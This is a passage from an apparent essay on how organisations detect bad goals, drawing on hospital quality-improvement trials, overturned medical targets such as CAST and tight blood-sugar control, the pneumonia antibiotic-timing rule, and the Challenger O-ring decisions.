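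Some steps improved much more than others. The share of patients whom staff weighed rose by 30 percentage points in the collaborative and by 7 in the control group, while the share who had a brain scan within 24 hours rose by about 13 points in both. Power and colleagues suggest that a ward team can easily start weighing patients, but a prompt scan needs several departments to cooperate. The collaborative also included weighing only as a proxy for careful nutrition management, and a ward can raise the weighing rate just by buying better scales.

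Power and colleagues designed the trial to measure whether staff did the nine things the collaborative had told them to do, not whether patients recovered better, so it could not have detected a goal failure. There was good evidence for steps such as giving aspirin early, and hospitals often have to rely on evidence like this. But a programme can meet a medical target that later research overturns, as some sepsis programmes did.

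A trial on hip and knee replacements measured both the target and patients' outcomes. Scrimshire, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Quality Improvement for Surgical Teams (QIST)*, assigned 41 hospital trusts to one of two collaboratives. One aimed to find and treat anaemia before surgery, so that fewer patients would need blood transfusions. The other aimed to clear a common bacterium from patients' skin and noses, so that fewer would get deep infections. Each group was the other's control.

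Among the 27 trusts that finished, staff delivered the anaemia programme for 61% of eligible operations and the infection programme for 74%, but patients did no better. In the anaemia group, 2.9% of operations led to a transfusion, compared with 2.3% in the other group. Deep infections with the bacterium followed 0.14% of operations in the infection group and 0.13% in the other.

This looks like a goal failure, because staff largely did what the programmes asked without any visible benefit, but both problems were also much rarer than the researchers had assumed. They had planned for transfusions in 6% of operations and infections in 0.75%, but found only 26 infections in more than 19,000 operations. The results are compatible with the infection programme having more than halved the odds of infection or having doubled them. The right goal may also depend on these rates. A hospital where 6%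 of patients need blood may be right to screen everyone for anaemia, but one where 2% do may have better uses for the money.

### The EPOCH trial

EPOCH, the largest of the English hospital trials, had the clearest outcome. *Effectiveness of a national quality improvement programme to improve survival after emergency abdominal surgery* (Peden, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) covers 15,873 patients in 93 hospitals, including some in Wales and Scotland. More than one in ten patients die within a month of this kind of surgery. Smaller studies had suggested that improvement programmes could save lives, but most had weak designs.

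All the hospitals began by giving their usual care. Every five weeks, another group joined the programme, in random order, until all had joined. This let the researchers compare patients before and after each hospital joined, and use the hospitals still waiting to account for general trends. The programme taught senior doctors to use PDSA cycles and feed data back to colleagues. Its goal was to introduce a 37-part care pathway, which experts had agreed on in advance, based on existing guidelines.

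Under the programme, as under usual care, 16% of patients died within 90 days of surgery. After adjustment, the risk of death was 11% higher with the programme (confidence interval 4% lower to 28% higher). The researchers had hoped to cut deaths from 25% to 22%, a relative fall of 12%. The trial included fewer patients than planned, but its result still makes a benefit of that size very unlikely.

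The two main explanations are that the pathway does not save lives and that the hospitals did not follow it closely enough to test it. Stephens, Peden and colleagues (2018) provide good evidence for the second in *Improving care at scale*. They asked the doctors in charge what they had done, and 77 of the 93 hospitals replied. Only 11 of the pathway's 37 parts had been a focus of improvement work at more than half of these hospitals, and 17 of the 77 said they had introduced a single pathway covering care before, during and after surgery. About a third had never used PDSA cycles, and only 5% had used them often. The doctors had no paid time for the work, and each hospital received £3,700.

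A national audit was also measuring eight of those 11 parts. The doctors may have chosen them because the data were available, or because they seemed the most important, which was presumably why the audit included them. Researchers who observed six of the hospitals found that teams also chose what they thought they could manage. At one hospital, staff picked a top ten because they expected too much resistance to the full list.

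Rupert Pearse, one of the trial's investigators, said in Queen Mary University of London's *Quality Improvement in emergency surgery shows no difference in patient survival* that the trial "tells us why our quality improvement didn't work". Levitt and March had warned that supporters of a failed policy tend to decide that the organisation did not pursue it vigorously enough. Here the supporters had evidence for this explanation, because the researchers had collected data, before anyone knew the result, on how hospitals used the programme. But the same evidence also makes EPOCH a poor test of the pathway. If most hospitals had introduced all 37 parts and deaths had stayed the same, doctors would have had a strong reason to reconsider the goal.

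The designs differ in what they could have revealed:

| Study | Goal fixed in advance | Separate outcome | Could researchers have detected a goal failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian weaving trial | 38 practices | Productivity and profit | Yes for owners, but hardly for workers or customers |
| Collaboratives in poorer countries | A topic and a recommended practice | Patients' health, in some studies | Sometimes, but few studies had control groups |
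| Stroke trial | Nine steps of care | None | No |
| Joint replacement trial | Two treatments before surgery | Transfusions and infections | Yes, if these had been more common |
| EPOCH | A pathway with 37 parts | Deaths | Yes, if hospitals had followed the pathway |

Even where a trial could have shown that a goal was wrong, the researchers would have discovered this, using a control group and outcome data from many hospitals, which a single hospital's improvement team doesn't have. In the joint replacement trial, a team could see from its own charts that more and more patients were receiving the treatment. But infections were so rare that the team could have gone on for years without learning whether the treatment helped. None of the trials compared teams that were free to replace the goal with teams that were not, so they provide almost no evidence about whether running cycles makes people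 better at finding bad goals.

### How teams run cycles in practice

Most improvement projects are much smaller than these trials, and their published results are much better. Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues (2019), in *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?*, reviewed 120 healthcare projects that used PDSA cycles and were published in journals in 2015 and 2016. Of these, 118 (98%) reported an improvement. But only 50 had set a numerical aim, and 32 of those reached it (27% of the total). Another 68 reported an improvement without having set a numerical aim.

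A project without a numerical aim can hardly fail, since its team can count almost any favourable change as a success. Successful projects are probably also more likely to be published, because people are less keen to write up a project that achieved nothing. A success rate of 98% is therefore weak evidence of how often PDSA works.

Knudsen and colleagues also checked whether the teams had followed the method by looking for four features: cycles that build on each other, regular data collection, small tests before full introduction, and an explanation of why the change should work. Of the 72 projects that described their cycles in enough detail, 57 linked their cycles and 48 collected data regularly, but only 26 explained why the change should work and only 10 began with a small test. Three projects had all four features. Some teams may have done more than they reported, though leaving out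 the explanation is harder to excuse than leaving out a detail about a pilot.

Better adherence would make it easier to tell whether a change worked. It wouldn't necessarily help with a bad aim, because a team could follow all four recommendations while pursuing one. Knudsen and colleagues could not have detected a bad aim in their review, because they compared each project with the aim its team had chosen, if any.

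*Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity* (McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues, 2019) examined records that teams kept as they worked through 421 cycles in 39 healthcare projects in north-west London. Using these records avoided some of the problems of published reports. Only seven cycles met all the researchers' criteria for good practice. Of the 294 cycles they checked for an explicit prediction, 36 (12%) contained one.

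If a team makes no prediction, a surprising result cannot count against the assumptions behind its plan. Suppose a clinic wants fewer missed appointments. The staff assume that most patients who miss one have forgotten it, so they text reminders. The share of appointments missed falls from 20% to 17%. If the staff made no prediction, they will probably record an improvement and send more reminders.

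Now suppose the team had written down that missed appointments should fall to about 8% if forgetting was the main cause. A result of 17% would mean the prediction had failed, which might lead staff to ask patients why they stayed away. They might learn that some couldn't afford the bus fare and others thought the appointments were useless. If the second group is right, filling appointments was the wrong goal, and the clinic should offer fewer of them.

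Staff have to write the prediction down before the result arrives, because afterwards it is easy to believe that they expected 17% all along. A prediction also tests only the assumptions it depends on. A prediction about missed appointments tests a theory of why patients miss them. To test the goal, the staff would need to predict something that attendance is supposed to achieve, such as a fall in patients' average blood pressure as attendance rises. If attendance rises but blood pressure doesn't fall, the staff have a reason to doubt that attendance was the right goal.

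This is roughly what Shewhart meant when he compared a specification to a hypothesis. McNicholas and colleagues checked only whether a cycle included an explicit prediction, so it is unclear whether any of the 36 concerned more than the immediate target. The teams' overall purpose was also set before they began, since the programme existed to put research findings into practice.

Changes to the training helped a little. In the first of three annual rounds of projects, teams had an intensive course at the start and little practical help afterwards, and none of the cycles that the researchers checked included a prediction. The organisers then spread the training out, used more healthcare examples and gave teams more hands-on support. The share of cycles with a prediction rose to 3% in the second round and 17.5% in the third.

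### Studies of certified organisations

The evidence on certification to quality standards such as ISO 9001 is weaker than the evidence from trials, because organisations choose whether to apply.

*The effect of certification and accreditation on quality management* compared 73 hospitals in seven European countries. Some had ISO 9001 certificates, some had accreditation (a similar check against standards written for healthcare), some had both, and some had neither. Outside assessors scored how each hospital organised its care for heart attacks, hip fractures, strokes and births. Certified hospitals tended to score better, but certification by itself made little difference to heart attack care. Its clearest association was with safety measures for stroke patients.

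Since the researchers looked at the hospitals only once, they could not tell whether certification had improved them. Well-run hospitals may have been more likely to apply because they had less reason to fear an inspection. The scores also covered who was responsible for a service and whether it had safety procedures. Hospitals may have put these in place to get certified, which could explain some of the association. None of the scores recorded whether patients recovered, so the study could not have detected a goal failure, such as a hospital that might have scored very well because it had excellent procedures for giving the wrong treatment.

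Reviews have not settled whether hospital accreditation is effective. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (Brubakk, Vist and colleagues, 2015) describes the evidence for its effectiveness as sparse, although hospitals still face pressure to seek accreditation. *Impact of hospital accreditation on quality improvement in healthcare* (Alhawajreh, Paterson and Jackson, 2023) still found inconsistent results.

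Studies of occupational safety certification have the same selection problem. Suppose certified factories have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have 5. If the certified factories already had 3 before they applied, certification did not lower their injury rate. Comparing factories before and after certification introduces another bias, because managers may apply after an unusually bad year, and injuries would then probably have fallen anyway.

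A study that counted injuries could show that a factory met every requirement of its safety system while its workers kept getting hurt. The researcher would need a source other than the factory's own log, such as hospital admissions. Otherwise, a factory may appear to become more dangerous when it starts keeping better records, or safer when workers stop reporting injuries because managers are rewarded for low figures.

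Researchers could avoid much of the selection problem by copying the stroke trial. They would recruit organisations that all wanted a certificate, help a random half get it straight away, and compare them with the rest a year later. The same design would work for AI developers that want to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, if the researchers also found out what the developers' users thought of the results.

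## Medical targets that were met and later overturned

Hospitals record deaths whether or not a target depends on them. Medicine therefore has well-documented cases in which doctors worked towards a target for years before other evidence showed that it was useless or harmful. In each case, we can trace who noticed, what evidence they used and how long it took.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

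Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors thought the extra beats could cause these deaths. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, an extra beat comes before the heart has filled properly and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Doctors therefore tried to suppress the extra beats with drugs. They could check whether a drug did this by counting the beats on a portable recorder, which was much quicker than waiting to see whether patients died.

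The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*). By April 1989, manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, though not all of them for this purpose. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes a large marketing campaign that played down the drugs' ability to cause dangerous rhythms. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* surveyed 65 specialists and found that 98% had patients whose rhythm had become worse on antiarrhythmic drugs. But cardiologists could not judge from a few bad reactions whether the drugs caused more deaths than they prevented.

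The US government-sponsored Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them (75%), found one that suppressed the extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already met the target. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

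The trial's independent safety board saw these figures on 11 April 1989. By the end of the month, the investigators had stopped giving the two drugs, and the FDA and the manufacturers had urged doctors to use them only for immediately life-threatening rhythms. Researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped in 1992 because it also increased deaths while suppressing the extra beats.

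A cardiologist would have struggled to discover this alone. At CAST's rates, a doctor with 50 such patients could expect one or two deaths in ten months without the drugs and about four with them. All the patients had damaged hearts, so none of these deaths would have looked strange, and a doctor who treated everyone had no untreated patients for comparison. Meanwhile, the heart recordings would have looked excellent because they showed fewer extra beats. Extra beats were a proxy, much like a reward model's score in AI training, and relying on them could also lead doctors to underrate good drugs. Maloney points out that beta-blockers improved survival after a heart attack, but apparently not by suppressing extra beats.

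Doctors may have overcorrected since then. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they extended the CAST result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

### Tight control of blood sugar

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001, researchers at one hospital reported a randomised trial of 1,548 patients in surgical intensive care. They gave one group enough insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL, and let it rise to 180–200 mg/dL in the other. The death rate was 4.6% in the tightly controlled group and 8.0% in the other, as Treggiari, Karir and colleagues recount in *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients* (2008).

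This was much better evidence than doctors had for suppressing extra heartbeats, because the researchers had counted deaths. But it came from one hospital, and about 60% of the patients had just had heart surgery. A second trial, in the same hospital's medical intensive care unit, found no clear reduction in deaths. Many professional organisations recommended tight control anyway, and *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes its adoption as relatively rapid.

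In the United States, glucose control also became a quality measure, which others use to judge a hospital and sometimes to decide how much to pay it. *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) describes how a measure based on surgical patients spread to other intensive care units. In 2007 and 2008, two American societies of diabetes and hormone specialists recommended tight control for critically ill patients.

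In 2009, NICE-SUGAR, a large randomised trial of surgical and non-surgical patients, found that more patients died within 90 days under tight blood sugar control, and more had dangerously low blood sugar. The same two societies loosened their target that year, according to *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*. In 2011, ten years after the trial that had made tight control popular, the American College of Physicians advised against it in critically ill patients.

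NICE-SUGAR was possible partly because some doctors had ignored the recommendations. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that intensive care units in the two countries had not adopted tight control before the trial, and that the trial's comparison group received almost exactly the units' usual care. If every hospital had met the target, researchers would have had to persuade some to abandon it before testing it.

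Hospital deaths among intensive care patients in the two countries also kept falling before and after NICE-SUGAR, regardless of how doctors managed blood sugar. A unit that introduced tight control during those years would probably have seen its death rate fall, and its staff might have credited the insulin.

### Sepsis bundles

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2004, an international campaign published guidelines for treating it and organised the main steps into two bundles, one for the first 6 hours and one for the first 24. The longer bundle covered ventilator settings, steroids, blood sugar (kept below about 150 mg/dL) and a drug called activated protein C.

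A trial published in 2001 suggested that activated protein C saved lives. A later trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, found no survival benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011, seven years after it had entered the bundle. Hospitals may have pursued this target less hard than the others, because they could meet it by following their own standard policy on the drug, even if they gave it to few patients.

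Meanwhile, the programmes that promoted the bundles seemed to be reducing deaths. Damiani, Donati and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Performance Improvement Programs on Compliance with Sepsis Bundles and Mortality*, combined the results of 48 studies with 434,447 patients and found an odds ratio for death of 0.66. The odds are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, so if 40 of every 100 patients would have died without a programme, about 31 would have died with one.

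The true benefit is probably smaller. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and their results differed far more than chance would explain (I² of 88%, where above 75% counts as high). Small studies with disappointing results also seemed to be missing, and when Damiani and colleagues adjusted for this, the odds ratio rose to 0.77. The five studies that followed hospitals over time, which best accounted for existing trends, gave an odds ratio of 0.80, or about 35 deaths instead of 40. The European studies gave 0.95, which is compatible with no benefit.

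Even if the programmes saved lives, some of their targets could have been useless. The 6-hour bundle included targets for the pressure and oxygen level in the large veins near the heart. The programmes increased the share of patients who reached both targets. Two large randomised trials later found that a treatment protocol based on these measurements did not improve survival. Damiani and colleagues did not test which parts of the bundles were associated with fewer deaths. They suggest that greater attention to sepsis may have mattered more than the bundles.

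A hospital's compliance data could not have shown whether a treatment was harmful. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 sepsis patients die under usual care. A programme raises the share of patients who get prompt antibiotics from 30% to 80%, and does the same for a slightly harmful drug. Of the 500 extra patients who get each treatment, the antibiotics save 50 and the drug kills 10, so deaths fall from 400 to 360. The team sees compliance rise equally for both treatments while deaths fall, which gives it good reason to keep the drug. If it had promoted only the antibiotics, deaths would have fallen to 350.

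Scoring the bundle as a whole makes the error harder to correct. If a patient's care counts as complete only when staff deliver every item, a hospital that stops giving the drug scores zero. Comparing patients who received the whole bundle with those who didn't could also mislead the team. Patients who die in the first few hours can't receive everything due within 24 hours, so patients with completed bundles would have better survival even if several items did nothing. To identify the harmful drug, the hospital would have to vary its use separately from that of the antibiotics, preferably at random and in far more patients than one hospital treats.

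### Antibiotics within four hours

Much of the evidence against the US rule on antibiotics for pneumonia came from individual hospitals. The rule was based on *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004), which used the records of patients over 65. Today's Hospitalist reported in *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia* that, of these patients, 11.6% of those who received antibiotics within four hours of arrival died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those who waited longer.

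The antibiotics may not have caused this difference. Doctors take longer to recognise pneumonia in patients who are confused or have no fever, and confusion can be a sign of severe illness. But guidelines had already recommended a four-hour limit in 2003. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, made it a quality measure. By late 2006, about 79% of pneumonia patients were receiving antibiotics within four hours, according to *Antibiotic timeframe now six hours* (2007).

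The way Medicare calculated the score encouraged doctors to treat people who didn't have pneumonia. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a cough and breathlessness, and 60 of them have pneumonia. If doctors wait for X-rays and treat 48 of the 60 within four hours, the hospital scores 80%. If they give everyone antibiotics on arrival, it scores 100%. The other 40 patients have taken antibiotics unnecessarily, but they don't affect the score, which covers only patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis. NEJM Clinician describes a survey in which 37% of academic emergency department heads who replied said they had responded to the rule by giving antibiotics before X-ray results were available.

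*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) used hospital records to compare all patients admitted with suspected pneumonia in the first half of 2003 with those admitted in the first half of 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%. But the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%, and the number of patients with a mistaken diagnosis rose from about 48 to about 131. Deaths did not change significantly.

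Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, also found that doctors diagnosed pneumonia less accurately after the limit fell from eight hours to four, and that patients were not treated noticeably faster. American Medical News (2008) reported that another study had linked the rule to a severe outbreak at a small rural hospital of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on.

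In April 2007, the National Quality Forum, which endorses US quality measures, stopped endorsing the four-hour limit because it had unintended consequences, and endorsed a six-hour limit instead. The Joint Commission also let hospitals leave out patients whose diagnosis had been uncertain. Medicare, however, could not drop the measure until it published its next annual rule, so hospitals kept reporting four-hour scores until the end of 2008 (Poyer, 2008, *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*).

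These changes relaxed the measure but did not replace it. Hospitals could record arrival and treatment times as before, because the officials who calculated the scores just applied the new time limit. Chassin, Loeb and colleagues (2010) argued in *Accountability Measures* that the fundamental flaw remained. Medicare and the Joint Commission retired the six-hour version at the end of 2011, according to *Joint Commission retires 4 out of 6 measures*.

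Whether the four-hour rule did widespread harm is disputed. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) covers 13,042 emergency visits by patients with breathing problems in a national sample of hospitals. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before public reporting began and 11% after, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. The researchers concluded that their results did not support relaxing the rule. They could not check whether individual diagnoses were right, and they did not know which hospitals had money at stake, so the rule may have done harm in some places without changing the national average. But the hospitals with bad results may also have been unusual.

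The case for keeping the rule was weak too. According to Esposito and colleagues, a 2008 review of the evidence behind it found no association between early antibiotics and patients' outcomes. The rule was probably a poor target, but the evidence that it harmed patients is much less certain than the evidence from CAST.

### A hospital that questioned its own target

Harborview Medical Center in Seattle is a more direct test of whether a hospital can discover a bad target from its own data. It introduced a blood sugar target of 80 to 130 mg/dL in 2002 and tightened it to 80 to 110 in 2003. Treggiari and colleagues compared deaths before and after these changes among 10,456 intensive care patients.

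The share of patients on an insulin drip rose from 9% to 43%, and average morning blood sugar fell from 144 to 129 mg/dL. A team that measured only these would have reported good progress, with more still to do. But the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below 65 mg/dL also rose, from 5% to 17%. The hospital death rate was 14.1% before the changes and 14.4% under the tightest target, so a simple chart of deaths would not have raised concern.

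But the later patients were slightly less ill on arrival, so fewer of them should have died. After adjusting for this, Treggiari and colleagues found that the odds of dying in intensive care were 26% higher under the tightest target (confidence interval 4% to 53%). The odds of dying in hospital were 15% higher, though this could have been due to chance. They concluded in February 2008, the year before NICE-SUGAR, that introducing tight control widely might be premature.

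Their data also show why the target had seemed sensible. Before the hospital had a protocol, patients with higher blood sugar were more likely to die. The figures imply that an extra 50 mg/dL was associated with about 47% higher odds of death. Like extra heartbeats, high blood sugar was a warning sign, but lowering it did not remove the danger.

This is a limited counter-example to the idea that only outside trials can expose a bad target. The researchers included an epidemiologist and a biostatistician, and few ward teams have either. Their data ended in February 2005, three years before they published. They also knew that recent randomised trials had failed to show a benefit, which made their own result easier to believe.

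Two earlier before-and-after studies at other hospitals had instead found fewer deaths under tight control, but neither had adjusted for how ill the patients were. A doctor who read all three studies could reasonably have been unsure what to do. Harborview's average blood sugar had also stayed about 20 mg/dL above the target range, so a supporter of tight control could say that the hospital had not pursued it hard enough. Treggiari and colleagues accepted this possibility and asked for more randomised trials.

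### Did outside trials do the correcting?

| Target | Time in use | Main evidence against it | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress extra heartbeats | About 4 years for flecainide (1985–1989) | CAST | The FDA and manufacturers |
| Keep blood sugar at 80–110 mg/dL | About 8 years (2001–2009) | NICE-SUGAR, after doubts from smaller trials and Harborview | Professional societies |
| Follow a policy on activated protein C | About 7 years (2004–2011) | PROWESS-SHOCK | The manufacturer, then the guideline's writers |
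| Give antibiotics within 4 hours | 4 to 5 years (2003–2008) | Reports from individual hospitals | The National Quality Forum, the Joint Commission and Medicare |

Outside trials supplied the decisive evidence in the first three cases, but not in the fourth, where published studies may not have been decisive either. The report on the *Clostridium difficile* outbreak appeared two months before the National Quality Forum's decision, but Kanwar and colleagues' paper appeared two months after. Complaints from doctors who had to follow the rule probably also mattered.

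Hospitals could see the problem with the antibiotic rule because the harm was common, appeared within days and was already in their records as a changed diagnosis. By a standard calculation, a team would need about 115 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct diagnoses from 76% to 59%. It would need about 350 per group to detect the difference in deaths in CAST. The groups would also have to be alike in other ways, which is why the researchers assigned patients at random. A hospital's own data are more likely to reveal a problem with a target that causes frequent, obvious harm than with one that causes a few extra deaths among patients who were already very ill.

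In all four cases, people found the fault by looking at something the target did not measure. According to Poyer's memo, Medicare retired a second pneumonia measure at the same time, which tracked whether hospitals checked patients' oxygen levels, because almost every hospital was scoring close to 100%. Compliance data can show that hospitals have little room left to improve on a target, but the data would look the same if the target were harmful.

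The trials could be seen as the checking step in an improvement cycle run by medicine as a whole, and CAST did test the target as a hypothesis, as Shewhart recommended. But nobody had scheduled these trials as part of adopting the targets. In *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), Wachter and colleagues recommended that reporting programmes build in ways to reassess their measures. Two years later, Chassin and colleagues wrote that a formal process for learning from experience with the measures was "largely absent today", although the National Quality Forum had by then endorsed more than 600 of them.

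Good evidence does not guarantee a quick correction either. Trials led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans had suggested that starting beta-blockers before surgery saved lives, and US organisations made the practice a quality measure. In 2008, a trial with more than 8,000 patients found that it increased deaths. Esposito and colleagues recount that European and American guidelines continued to recommend the practice. In 2012, Poldermans's university hospital reported scientific misconduct in the original research. The European guidelines did not advise against the practice for low- and intermediate-risk surgery until 2014.

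### Cases chosen because they failed

These cases are famous because the targets failed, so they can't show how often medical targets are wrong. Many seem to be sound. Chassin and colleagues tested 28 of the Joint Commission's core measures against four criteria of their own, including strong evidence of benefit and little risk of unintended harm, and judged that 22 met all four. One of the 22 was prescribing beta-blockers to patients leaving hospital after a heart attack, which rose from 87% of eligible patients in 2002 to 98% in 2009. Of the six measures that failed, the antibiotic measure was the only one they rejected because it might cause harm.

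This selection also affects the evidence on who finds bad targets. If a ward team soon notices that a new target is causing trouble and drops it, nobody runs a national trial and few people hear of it. The well-known cases therefore tend to be those that local teams missed, which makes improvement cycles look worse at finding bad goals than they are. But bad targets that nobody has found, either on a ward or in a trial, are missing too, and hospitals may still be meeting some of them.

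A fairer method is to start with a full set of targets and follow them all. Esposito and colleagues cite an analysis that did this for the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines over several years. Recommendations not supported by several randomised trials were the most likely to be revised. A revised recommendation was not necessarily wrong, and the analysis does not show whether doctors' own data prompted any of the changes. But it suggests that people can identify the targets most likely to need correction at the time they adopt them, before patients are harmed.

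## Accident investigations and gradual drift

The medical targets were wrong from the start, and doctors kept them until other evidence turned up. At NASA, the US space agency, engineers began with a sound standard for a seal on the space shuttle, but managers loosened it in one review after another. On 28 January 1986 the seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

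The Challenger accident is unusually well documented. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, appointed by President Reagan, published its report in June 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan then studied the accident for most of a decade and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes using more than 122,000 pages of archived NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She calls what she found the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what its own standards once ruled out.

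### What the O-rings were for

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol built each booster in sections, and two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint between sections. Workers packed putty in front of the rings to keep burning gas off the rubber. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to take over. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the design allowed for no damage to them.

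In 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly instead of closing as designed. The wider gap meant that the secondary ring, the backup seal, might lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", then drafted two memos of protest, which a superior signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to either.

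In December 1982, Marshall officially classified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA's rules required one, so headquarters waived the rule the following March, a week before a launch. Many managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and they relied on it when they later accepted damage to the primary ring.

### How the limit moved

Before every launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review. Contractors certified their own parts in writing, managers at successive levels examined the evidence, and the review ended with a meeting at headquarters about two weeks before the flight. Participants were supposed to deal with problems from earlier missions. The reviews and the inspections after each flight formed a complete improvement cycle.

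| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How reviewers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | They accepted that some erosion might happen again |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in several joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring | They called the risk acceptable because exposure was brief and there was a backup |
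| April 1985 | One primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its secondary ring had also eroded | They blamed a weak leak test, and a manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| October 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in two joints | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |

Until early 1984, any erosion violated the design. Thiokol then calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and showed in a laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. That left a margin of about 5%. The decisive change was that erosion, previously a sign that the design was wrong, now had a permitted range, so reviewers could approve a damaged seal because the damage was within that range.

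The April 1985 flight produced nearly twice the erosion that the calculation allowed. If a specification is a hypothesis, as Shewhart held, this result refuted it. Engineers instead concluded that the ring had never sealed, a fault that putty had hidden during a leak test, and that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed. This may well have been true. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the damage was in a joint at the nozzle, and that if the analysis was wrong there, it was suspect for the joints between sections too.

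The remedy was a stronger leak test. Workers tested a joint by pumping air into it, but the air could blow holes in the putty that later let jets of gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage at those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both organisations knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because it gave them better evidence that each ring was in place.

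A commissioner suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, that the agency had raised its limits as the damage grew. Mulloy agreed that this had happened after the primary ring failed to seal. As in the earlier calculation of goal erosion, people compared each new result with the latest standard instead of the first one. Reviewers also accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches when the worst they had seen was 0.053 inches, so erosion could worsen over the next few flights and still fall within the limit.

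### Did the reviews break down?

A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1986 that the reviews had worked as designed. Their purpose was to turn known problems into acceptable risks, so a review could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that managers had already accepted. Vaughan came to a similar conclusion, although she had chosen Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct. She began with the three most controversial occasions on which managers appeared to have broken the rules, and found that they had followed the rules each time. Waivers, which looked like evasions to outsiders, were a formal procedure with signatures.

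Parts of the system did malfunction. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Brian Russell, who drafted the request to close this one, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Information also got lost on its way up. After the flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing identified low temperature as a concern. The version that reached headquarters was a single page that didn't mention temperature, much as the memos about Product X had shrunk on their way to Argyris's executives.

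Still, better reporting might not have been enough. In August 1985, headquarters received a detailed history of the damage, along with advice that it was safe to keep flying. NASA then flew five more missions before Challenger's final flight. The commission judged that the history alone should have led to corrective action before the first of them.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 20°F overnight. Cold rubber springs back into shape slowly, and in flight the joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. In one of Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

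According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that evening that it should not launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the rings had flown. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against launching, could not quantify the danger.

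Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections until it was clear that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol changed its recommendation. Lund later explained that contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

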